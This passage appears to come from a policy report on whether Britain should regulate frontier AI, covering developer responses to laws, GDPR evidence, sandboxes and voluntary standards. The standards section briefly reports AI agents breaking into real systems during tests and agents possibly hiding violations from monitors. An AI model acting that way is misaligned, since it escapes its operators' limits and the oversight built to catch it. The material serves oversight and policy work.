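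The effect of a law would also depend on its wording. If Parliament had required developers to let AISI test a model before its release in Britain, Anthropic could have complied by continuing not to release Mythos 5.1 there. The law would have stopped British customers from getting the model before AISI did, but it would not have given AISI earlier access.

The officials' fear about a regulator is plausible for a different reason. The White House may be willing to let a foreign research body see American models but less willing if the results could lead to fines on American companies, though nobody has tested this. The business committee's plan to separate the regulator from AISI would reduce the risk if American officials believed the two were separate.

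### How developers have responded to AI laws elsewhere

In May 2023, Altman said in London that OpenAI might have to stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which legislators were still writing. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened several offices in the EU.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but they must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

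The Commission offered a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act, but was still bound by the Act. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and Europeans got it at the same time as Americans. This is good evidence that disclosure and testing duties need not delay a major model, though it would be stronger if the Commission's power to impose fines had not started only in August 2026.

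Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat developers that had signed the European code as complying with the state's rules, which suggests that it objected more to duplication than to the duties themselves. Neither company left California, but this is weak evidence about whether a company would leave Britain, because most of these developers have their headquarters and much of their staff in California.

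New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is a closer comparison. Most frontier developers are based elsewhere and could in principle refuse to serve New Yorkers, but opponents of the bill fought it politically instead. A campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor. Still, a company that left New York would lose many of the banks and media companies it most wants as customers, and it would find part of its own country harder to give up than a foreign market.

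None of these three laws makes a developer wait for official approval before a release. They support Byrne on incident reports, published safety plans and probably access for testers. They are much weaker evidence of how companies would react to a British regulator that could hold back a model, which is closer to what Reynolds warned about.

### Products that reached Europe late

Some AI products and online services have reached Europe late, and Britain has often had them sooner.

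| Product | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Meta's Threads | July 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

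Reynolds could fairly cite the first four. Britain has a real advantage that it might lose, and Europe's ten-month wait for Claude was long. But every product in the table reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Existing law or a company's own caution can also delay a product. Google delayed Bard after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Britain waited more than two months for Sora, though it had no AI law.

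Meta went further in 2024, saying it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The licence for its Llama 3.2 models denied companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal versions. Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection, after regulators had objected to its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. A British bill could reduce unpredictability by fixing deadlines and stating what evidence a regulator may ask for.

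Companies have also pulled out of Britain or withdrawn features there. Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for online backups in February 2025, after the Home Office secretly ordered it to provide access to the backups. Imgur, an image-sharing site, blocked British users that September, while the Information Commissioner was preparing to fine its owner over children's data. Apple thought the order would force it to weaken a product it sold worldwide, and Imgur probably earned little in Britain.

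### X and the Grok images

Britain's sharpest dispute with an AI company came in January 2026. Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, had been asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in underwear or sexual poses. Grok often produced the images and posted them publicly. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, which Downing Street called insulting to the victims. Three days later Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, under which it can ask a court to block a service in Britain. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that all options were open.

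Musk accused the government of looking for an excuse to censor X. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, threatened legislation to sanction Starmer and Britain if the government banned X. Even so, on 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, and that it would block such images where they were illegal.

X therefore changed its product within days and kept its British users. Britain's own influence is hard to measure, because Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok and regulators in other countries were also asking questions. The change was also incomplete, as Reuters found in early February that Grok still sometimes made sexualised pictures of people even when a reporter said they had not consented.

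The case partly supports Byrne, but Britain already had a law with a serious penalty, and hardly anybody would defend the harm in public. A dispute over whether a new model's safety tests were good enough would be more technical, and the company might have much more public sympathy if British users were waiting for the model.

Washington's threats are a reason to expect retaliation against a law that mainly affects American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs, and limits on American chip exports, against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. The next month Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement that included working together on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*. A frontier AI law would not necessarily conflict with such a vague phrase,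 but American negotiators could say it did.

### A bargaining example

A company that cares only about money will stay in Britain if its profit there is greater than the cost of complying plus the cost of setting a precedent. Other countries may copy a rule once the company has accepted it. Meta has blocked news on its platforms in Canada since August 2023 because a law there would have made it pay publishers. Meta could have afforded to pay in Canada alone, but other governments were considering similar laws.

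Suppose a developer makes £300 million a year in Britain, and a duty to report incidents and give AISI access would cost it £20 million a year. The company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that other countries will copy the duty, which would cost it £500 million, so it puts the expected cost of the precedent at £100 million. The invented figures below, in millions of pounds a year, compare this duty with a law under which a regulator must approve each model.

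| Law | Profit at stake | Compliance | Precedent | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and access in Britain | 300 | 20 | 100 | 180 |
| Approval in Britain alone | 300 | 80 | 300 | −80 |
| Approval in Britain, with the same tests already required by American law | 300 | 10 | 50 | 240 |
| Approval by Britain and several partners together | 1,200 | 120 | 250 | 830 |

The company would accept the reporting duty but would leave if Britain alone required approval. It would still make £220 million a year if it complied, but it would leave because it fears that other countries would do the same as Britain. Ministers could lower that fear by promising not to promote the law abroad, but this would conflict with their hope of leading the world on AI safety.

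If American law required the same tests, the company would already have paid for most of them, and Britain would no longer be setting the precedent. A British regulator could accept the American results and ask only for what they left out. Such an American law is more realistic than it was a year ago. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the United States is particularly well placed to shape global governance, so OpenAI would presumably prefer British rules that followed American ones.

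American tests might still be a poor substitute. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the security review under discussion in August would cover only closed models, and it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details. A British regulator could not rely on results it was not allowed to see. And if Washington forbade a company to share a model with Britain, as it briefly did in effect in September, the profits in the table would hardly matter, because no developer would give up its home market to keep its British one.

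The example also leaves out the cheapest response, which is to release a model late. If a three-month delay in Britain costs the company £25 million and preparing the paperwork for a launch-day release costs £40 million, it will delay. In Europe, companies have delayed products much more often than they have permanently withdrawn them. If a British law did reduce access, it would therefore probably do so by delaying models for a few months. That delay may be acceptable if it makes models used in a hospital safer, but it could seriously disadvantage people defending a power grid against attackers who already have the new model.

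### The Sovereign AI Fund and public computing

Ministers want Britain to depend less on decisions made in other countries. In the Lords, the Conservative Lord Markham asked how the government would keep reliable access to foreign models after the American restrictions. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, mentioned the Sovereign AI Fund and a plan to support AI hardware in her reply (Parallel Parliament). The government has set aside up to £500 million for the fund, which invests in British AI companies.

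That is a reasonable sum for backing start-ups, but far too little to build a rival to the American models. Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year, about 4,000 times as much. The fund could give Britain leverage if it helped a company make something that American developers need, such as a component for AI chips or a way to check how a chip has been used. The Carnegie Endowment similarly describes British AI companies in general as something Britain could offer the United States and China in return for those countries' capabilities. But successful British start-ups often move to America or sell themselves to American companies. So the government would need some lasting control over the technology, and private investors might pay less for companies with such conditions attached.

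Public computing has more immediate uses. Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, can run open-weight models, which would give hospitals and government departments a fallback if an American company withdrew. AISI can also use it to study such models. Isambard-AI is the largest British machine, but its 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips could not train a competitive frontier model in a reasonable time. xAI's main site in Memphis had about 200,000 in 2025.

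More computing capacity would therefore reduce the damage to Britain from losing access, so it could bargain harder. Britain would still depend on the United States, because the chips are American and Trump has threatened to restrict chip exports to punish countries for digital rules. Britain would have to buy the machines before a dispute began.

### Acting with other countries

Joint action looks most promising in the bargaining example because it raises the profit at stake by more than it raises the cost of complying. Britain has about 69 million people and the EU about 450 million, so a developer would find it much harder to give up both markets than just the British one. The EU already has binding duties, and South Korea has required safety measures for very powerful models since January 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, several of which Britain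 helped set up.

Britain could start by accepting the safety reports that developers already write under the European code. This would give companies little extra work and set no new precedent. But Britain would be following rules it has no part in writing, which many supporters of Brexit wanted to avoid. British officials could limit this problem by judging the reports themselves, and AISI's experts might well ask better questions about them than the people who first received them.

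Countries in a broader group would want different things, since some worry most about losing control of AI and others about jobs, copyright or being left without the technology. Any of them might make a private deal with Washington to get early access to a model. The United States and China are both in the G20, so an agreement there would remove most of the risk Reynolds described, but either could refuse to sign. A smaller agreement with Europe, South Korea and perhaps Canada and Japan would be easier to reach. It would give American developers a strong commercial reason to stay, although Washington could still forbid them to share a model.

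## Whether early regulation slows innovation and adoption

Even if every American developer kept selling in Britain, a law could hold back British firms that build AI products or want to use them. Supporters of restraint expect it to, but the MPs who want a law expect it to help, because they think people and businesses will use more AI if they trust it. Economists have measured how several earlier regulations affected new products and investment, but they know much less about trust.

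### How rules can slow or speed a technology

Critics of AI regulation point out that rules can deter small firms because much of the cost of complying is fixed. The European Commission estimates that the EU's AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). TechRound's *Experts Comment* puts the cost of legal, technical and monitoring work in six figures, so a small firm may pay several times what the Commission estimates.

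Uncertainty can also deter investment, sometimes before any rule exists. In January 2026 a peer complained that AI companies had to prepare for measures that might be heavy-handed and were meanwhile "left in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament). The complaint is about indecision more than regulation, since either a clear law or a credible promise not to pass one would end the uncertainty.

Some argue that rules speed adoption by making customers more willing to buy. A hospital may refuse to buy an AI diagnostic tool because it cannot judge the tool's safety and does not know who would pay if the tool harmed a patient. If the law required tests and settled who was liable, the hospital might buy it. Careful developers would gain too, because customers could tell them apart from careless ones.

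Early regulation can slow innovation and encourage adoption at the same time. A rule might halve the number of products on sale but make people more willing to use those that remain.

### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, while Britain was still a member. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47.2 per cent.

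The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Higher costs therefore kept out many apps that people would have used, which suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps. They did not put a value on privacy, though apps became less intrusive.

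Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused much of the fall. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it then removed many outdated ones. Its store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed in the quarter when the law took effect.

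This criticism is convincing about the apps that disappeared, but less so about the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up could have had no effect. However, Apple had tightened its rules against near-identical apps in 2017, which may explain some of that fall. Comparing affected apps with unaffected ones cannot settle the matter, because the GDPR covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based.

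Developers' accounts suggest that the law did have some effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the effect.

### Venture capital after the same law

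Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, calculated how much investment in young technology companies changed in the EU, including Britain, and subtracted the change in the United States over the same period. This removes the effect of a boom or slump that hits both places equally.

The first version of the study found that, after the GDPR took effect, EU companies made 17.6 per cent fewer investment deals a week than if they had kept pace with American ones. The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31 per cent for companies that relied heavily on data and 30.3 per cent for companies up to three years old. The overall fall was largest in the first six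 months, which suggests that some of it came from uncertainty that later eased.

Comparing Europe with the United States can exaggerate Europe's loss. Suppose each has 100 deals and ten move from Europe to the United States. Europe has lost 10 per cent of its deals but now has 18 per cent fewer than the United States. Fewer deals also do not necessarily mean less innovation, because investors may have dropped the weakest companies first.

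Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) later found, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, that American investors became less likely to lead a group investing in a European company or to fund one alone. This matters to Britain because many of its AI companies hope to raise money in America.

### French firms with 49 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to measure how firms respond to a sudden increase in regulation. Unusually many French firms have just under 50 employees, and these firms are less likely to innovate.

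Firms near the threshold might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law. So Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Most innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

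Two details make the result less discouraging for supporters of an AI law. First, the loss was confined to incremental patents and did not extend to radical inventions, apparently because a firm that expects to bear the cost of crossing the threshold wants an invention big enough to justify it. Second, the rules were labour rules, which apply to a firm's whole workforce whatever the firm makes.

The result still matters for drafting a frontier law with a revenue threshold. A developer just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there, for instance by selling part of its business. Duties that start light and increase with revenue would weaken that incentive.

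### What the financial sandbox achieved

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the world's first regulatory sandbox for financial technology. Firms try a new product on a limited number of customers for six months, with a case officer to guide them through the rules. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the first five groups of firms, for which the FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants.

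Because the groups entered at different times, the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Over two years, entering the sandbox raised the capital a firm attracted by 15 per cent, or about $700,000. It also raised a firm's chance of attracting any capital by half. Seventy-five per cent of sandbox firms were still operating at the end of the study, compared with 60 per cent of similar firms that never took part.

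The gains were larger for small, young firms, and much of the extra money came from foreign and first-time investors. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less. So the sandbox seems to have helped by reassuring investors who knew little about a firm and by explaining the rules to managers who did not understand them. This is some of the best evidence that a regulator's involvement can create trust, though it concerns investors' trust rather than customers'.

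The FCA chose the firms for their promising ideas, and some may have put off raising money until they had a place. Comparing early with late entrants reduces this problem but does not remove it. Investors might also have given sandbox firms money that would otherwise have gone to their competitors. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) eases that concern somewhat, as it found that the sandbox also had benefits beyond the firms taking part.

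### Early evidence on the AI Act

It is harder to judge whether the AI Act has slowed European innovation, because many of its duties have not yet taken effect. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) examined 4.7 million European patent applications for signs of damage from the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's climate programme. EU patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three, and the EU did better than the United States in AI. The number of privacy patents fell relative to other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. Tomić and Dragičević attribute about 2 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, and the rest to differences such as the depth of capital markets and the mix of industries.

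The AI figures are fair evidence that proposing the Act in 2021 did not cause a collapse in patenting, but they cannot show the effect of complying with it. Patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing, so data released in February 2026 include hardly any applications filed after August 2024, when the Act became law. Europe was also spending heavily on chips and AI research at the time.

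*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that when the Commission proposed the Act, shares in companies that were well established in the EU and hiring quickly for AI had better returns than others. Investors apparently thought that experience of European rules would be an advantage, which fits the fear that regulation protects established firms from newcomers. The EU formed fewer AI start-ups relative to the United States after the proposal, but the American investment boom that followed ChatGPT makes the cause hard to identify.

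Investment totals are weak evidence for or against a policy. Very large deals made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), so one company's fundraising can greatly change a country's figures. The same caution applies to the record sum that British AI companies raised in the first half of 2026.

Surveys of developers are no better as evidence. TechRound cites one from February 2026 in which 58 per cent of EU and UK developers said that regulation had delayed a launch. Developers who dislike regulation are probably keener to answer such a survey. Britain also had no AI law, so the British respondents who reported delays must have meant other laws or the rules of countries where they sell.

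### What the EU postponed

In June 2026 the EU postponed part of its AI Act. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). National governments gave their final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | New start |
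|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | No change |
| Enforcement against general-purpose models | August 2026 | No change |

The European Parliament said that delaying deadlines in the EU AI Act would prevent legal uncertainty. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, so firms faced a deadline without knowing what would satisfy it. Politicians also spoke of reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who considers the Act too demanding, thought they had achieved little of this, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Mills (2026) confirms in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended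 to December 2027* that the main duties for high-risk uses stayed the same. However, ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* mentions simpler obligations for smaller organisations and new restrictions on AI that makes intimate images without consent.

Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argued in January that a delay would weaken the EU, whose rules other countries often adopt. A delay can also disadvantage companies that prepared on time, since they have paid for compliance before their competitors.

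The postponement that British opponents of regulation cite as a warning is mostly a warning about broad rules. The EU delayed the duties that fall on thousands of organisations and kept those that fall on the developers of general-purpose models. A frontier AI law of the kind the business committee wants would resemble the part the EU kept, while the bill that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would resemble the part it delayed. In either case, Parliament could avoid the EU's mistake by starting each duty only after the regulator has published guidance on how to meet it.

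### A law for a few large developers

Most of the evidence of harm from regulation comes from rules that applied to many firms, most of them small. Suppose a law on frontier AI costs a developer £20 million a year. For a developer with revenue of £20 billion, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue, which is unlikely to change how much research it does. A new frontier developer already needs billions of pounds for computing, so compliance would be a small part of the cost of entry.

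But a frontier law could affect small firms indirectly. Developers might raise their prices, or write contracts that pass their new duties to customers. They might also release models late in Britain, which would delay every British firm that builds on them. A rule that directly binds six companies could therefore slow thousands of others. None of the studies of apps, venture capital or French employers measures these indirect effects.

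A law that discouraged one frontier developer could also do more damage than the GDPR did by discouraging one app maker. An app usually has a substitute among the millions of others. But if one of six frontier developers stopped selling in Britain, customers would lose a large part of their choice.

The studies are a better guide to the economic effects of a broad AI bill. If Parliament put duties on every organisation that uses AI in recruitment or lending, it should expect some small firms to drop products and some investors to hesitate, at least for the first year. Protecting workers and borrowers might justify those losses.

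### The £400 billion estimate

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee bases its economic case on estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research body for mostly rich countries. The OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in labour productivity (output per hour of work) by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade. The committee calculates that the top of that range could mean up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

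The committee applied the percentages to the current size of the economy. If £38 billion is 1.3 per cent of annual output, the economy produces about £2.92 trillion a year. An extra 1.3 per cent of growth a year for ten years would make the economy 1.013^10 = 1.138 times as large, and 13.8 per cent of £2.92 trillion is £403 billion. At 0.4 per cent, the same calculation gives £119 billion, so the bottom of the range is less than a third of the headline figure.

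The calculation assumes that people work as many hours as before. If AI replaces some workers who do not find other jobs, output per hour could rise by 1.3 points while total output rises by less.

If regulation delays all adoption by a year, the economy will have nine years of gains by the end of the decade instead of ten.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra growth each year | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
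| Extra output in the first year | £12bn | £38bn |
| Extra output in the tenth year | £119bn | £403bn |
| Loss in the tenth year from a one-year delay | £12bn | £43bn |
| Total loss over ten years from a one-year delay | £119bn | £403bn |

A one-year delay moves every year's gain back by a year, so the total loss over the decade equals the gain in the tenth year, which is the largest. Opponents of a law could fairly quote these large figures, but a frontier law would be very unlikely to stop all adoption for a year. If new models reached Britain three months late and all the gains moved back by the same amount, the loss would be about £100 billion on the high estimate.

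Even that is probably far too high, because most businesses have not yet made full use of the models they already have and would lose little by waiting for a newer one. If only a tenth of the gains depend on having the newest model, a three-month delay would cost about £10 billion over the decade on the high estimate, or £3 billion on the low one.

Greater trust could make up for a delay by speeding adoption afterwards. After a one-year delay, AI would have to add 1.45 percentage points to growth each year instead of the planned 1.3, about 11 per cent more, for the economy to catch up by the tenth year. To recover the output lost in the meantime as well, AI's contribution to growth would have to be about 22 per cent higher than planned. After a three-month delay, it would have to be about 5 per cent higher to do both.

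If 40 in every 100 firms would have used AI without a law, and the gains rise in line with the number of firms using it, then 42 would have to use it to make up for a three-month delay, and 49 to make up for a one-year delay. A well-designed law could plausibly persuade two more firms in every 100 to use AI, but persuading nine more would be a remarkable achievement.

Preventing a disaster could matter more than persuading hesitant buyers. If a serious accident early in the decade frightened people enough to set adoption back two years, the loss would be about £760 billion on the high estimate. A law that delayed all the gains by three months would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such an accident by about 13 percentage points. If the law cost only £10 billion, a little over one point would be enough. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, but the calculation shows that the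 case for a law depends heavily on whether it would prevent accidents.

### Whether trust leads people to use AI

Ministers share the committee's view that adoption depends on trust. Narayan told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that Britain would capture the opportunity "only if people adopt it with trust". Neither the committee's growth estimate nor Narayan's remark is evidence that regulation would produce that trust.

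In surveys, most people say laws would make them more comfortable with AI, but people often use products that make them uncomfortable. Chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users before any country required developers to test them. Casual users evidently did not need a law to reassure them, so a British one would probably have little effect on how much they use AI.

Businesses also hold back from using AI for more ordinary reasons. When the Office for National Statistics asked British firms about AI in 2023, 39 per cent said they had difficulty finding a use for it, 21 per cent mentioned cost and 16 per cent mentioned a lack of skills. A frontier law would not help with any of these. AI has improved much since then, so fewer firms may now struggle to find a use for it, and worries about safety may have become relatively more important.

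Trust probably matters most to organisations that have to answer for mistakes, such as hospitals, banks and councils. A clear rule on liability might encourage them to adopt AI more than a safety test they don't understand. Ministers could test this by introducing a liability rule in one sector before others and comparing how quickly organisations buy AI. The claim that regulation would speed adoption is reasonable but largely untested, whereas there is fairly good evidence that badly prepared regulation deters small firms.

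### The Regulatory Innovation Office and the AI Growth Lab

British ministers have tried to reduce the burden of regulation without abandoning it. The Regulatory Innovation Office, one such attempt, brings regulators together, funds some of their experiments and presses ministers to change rules that hinder innovation. It cannot approve products or overrule regulators. Its early priorities included drones, space, engineering biology, and AI in healthcare.

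One scheme it has supported is the AI Airlock, in which the medicines regulator works with developers of AI medical devices to find out what safety evidence they should provide. This is useful when a device keeps changing after approval, which older rules did not anticipate. But the first round involved only a handful of products, too few to show whether patients get safe devices sooner.

In October 2025 ministers proposed a more ambitious regulatory sandbox for AI products, called the AI Growth Lab. They suggested starting in fields such as healthcare, transport, professional services and robotics, and took evidence until January 2026. The Startup Coalition was still urging them to move faster later that year.

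The FCA's results do not show that the lab would work. The financial sandbox helped firms mainly through advice and supervision, which the FCA could offer under its existing powers. Relaxing a rule set by an Act of Parliament normally requires another Act to allow it. The government might therefore get much of the benefit sooner by giving small AI firms a case officer who can explain the rules, and reserving the power to relax them for cases where a rule is the obstacle.

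Neither scheme would do much for the largest developers, which can afford their own lawyers. They would benefit more from quick decisions and settled guidance from any frontier regulator.

If the lab goes ahead and attracts more suitable applicants than it can take, the government could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare the firms that got a place with those that did not, which would avoid the main weakness of the FCA study. They should also record any harm to the firms' customers, which the amount of capital raised does not measure.

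## Whether voluntary standards can do the work of law

The EU passed its AI Act first, then postponed part of it because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. British ministers want experts to write down good practice now, and would leave Parliament to decide later whether to require it. A frontier AI law would add little if developers would follow a good standard without one.

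### How a practice becomes a standard

Most standards begin as something a few specialists already do. For example, one laboratory might find a reliable way to keep AI agents inside a test system, others copy it, and somebody publishes guidance. At that stage people call it best practice. It becomes a technical standard when a recognised standards body rewrites it as precise requirements and its members approve the text.

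Three of these bodies matter most to Britain. BSI, the national standards body, publishes British Standards and represents the country at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where each country has one vote. An ISO standard goes through several drafts and usually takes about three years. ETSI writes European standards for telecommunications and digital technology. Companies can join ETSI directly, and in weighted votes the larger ones, which pay higher fees, get more votes. None of the three belongs to the EU, so Britain kept its place in them after Brexit.

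In a standard, "shall" conventionally introduces a requirement and "should" introduces a recommendation. A requirement also has to be something an auditor can check. An auditor can check whether a developer records every agent with internet access, but not whether the developer is prudent.

### From a British code to a European standard

The government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI went through all these stages.

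| Date | Document | Who agreed it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI development | Cyber agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart |
| January 2025 | Code of practice | The UK government, after a public consultation |
| April 2025 | Technical specification | An ETSI committee |
| January 2026 | European standard EN 304 223 | National standards bodies |

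The code has 13 principles, which cover AI systems from design to retirement. For example, organisations should train staff to recognise threats specific to AI, keep track of their data and models, and dispose of them securely.

Britain got its text adopted across Europe about a year after publishing it, which is quick for a standard, but the whole process took 26 months. If the length of cyber task that AI can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in 2025, it grows more than ninefold in that time. The principles are general enough to remain useful, and they deal with the fairly familiar problem of protecting a computer system from attackers. They help much less with AI agents that attack somebody else's system, because specialists have not yet agreed what good practice is.

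### How a voluntary standard gains force

A buyer can make a standard a condition of purchase. Since 2014 the government has required many of its suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections such as prompt software updates. A department could demand EN 304 223 in the same way, without a new law. Raconteur, a business magazine, advises private buyers to develop their own purchasing and contract standards for AI rather than defer to AISI. If a hospital's contract requires a standard and the supplier ignores it, the hospital can sue.

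Insurers can also require firms to meet a standard, or charge less to those that do. The government reports that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims, though some of that difference must be because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. Insurance is less promising for the worst risks from frontier AI, because insurers have no claims history to price from and will not cover unlimited losses.

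The strongest way to give a voluntary standard legal effect is to refer to it in law. Since April 2024, British rules on internet-connected products, such as baby monitors, have let manufacturers show compliance by meeting parts of a European standard that grew out of a British code. A published standard that no statute mentions can still matter in court, for instance as good evidence in a negligence claim of what a careful developer would have done.

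Buyers have little influence over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. A large customer could ask for promises about internal safety, but it would struggle to check them and might not want to lose the product it buys from the company. For the risks of internal use, voluntary standards depend mostly on the developer's willingness to follow them.

### AISI's plans for best practice

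The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to start with internal development. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), published on 12 October, argues that models have improved faster than several of the practices used to oversee them and manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, places the gaps in the cycle of training and evaluation. AISI hopes to develop new technical practices and controls for that stage with companies and other governments, and thinks they could later inform formal standards.

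The priority is sensible because the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's four break-ins and AISI's own failed exercise all happened during tests. But AISI wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", so the plan depends on developers agreeing to practices that may slow their work.

The AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2 December 2026) describes one of the technical difficulties. Monitorability is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. Many monitoring techniques are new, nobody understands their limits well, and some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. If a standard required a specific technique, that technique might soon stop being useful.

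It could specify a result instead. A developer might have to plant 100 fake violations among its agents' records, for instance, and show that its monitors catch at least 95. Such a rule would still apply when monitoring techniques changed. But monitors that passed could still miss real violations, because an agent might hide them better than people hid the fakes.

American agencies have already published practical guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". It appeared in October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, and covers five stages:

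- prepare technical controls and train staff to respond
- watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitors themselves work
- keep the evidence and shut the activity down
- strengthen containment before the agents start again
- tell the people affected, the government and the public

The agencies tied each stage to an existing cyber security standard, so companies can add the practices to procedures they already have. They also defined the kind of incident they mean, which British ministers have yet to do. Under the agencies' definition, an agent must take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise limits its operator has set. Anthropic's models were following instructions to attack simulated systems when they broke into real ones, so a company in that position might argue that the actions were not "uninstructed" and the definition did not apply.

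Developers are writing guidance too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI did not say who should require it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, has published a series of reports, including *Frontier Capability Assessments*, on how companies test for dangerous abilities, and *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), on safeguards such as software that blocks harmful requests.

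### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain has asked AI developers for written safety policies since 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that ministers encouraged companies to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies jointly promised that each would publish a safety policy before the next summit, in February 2025, and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

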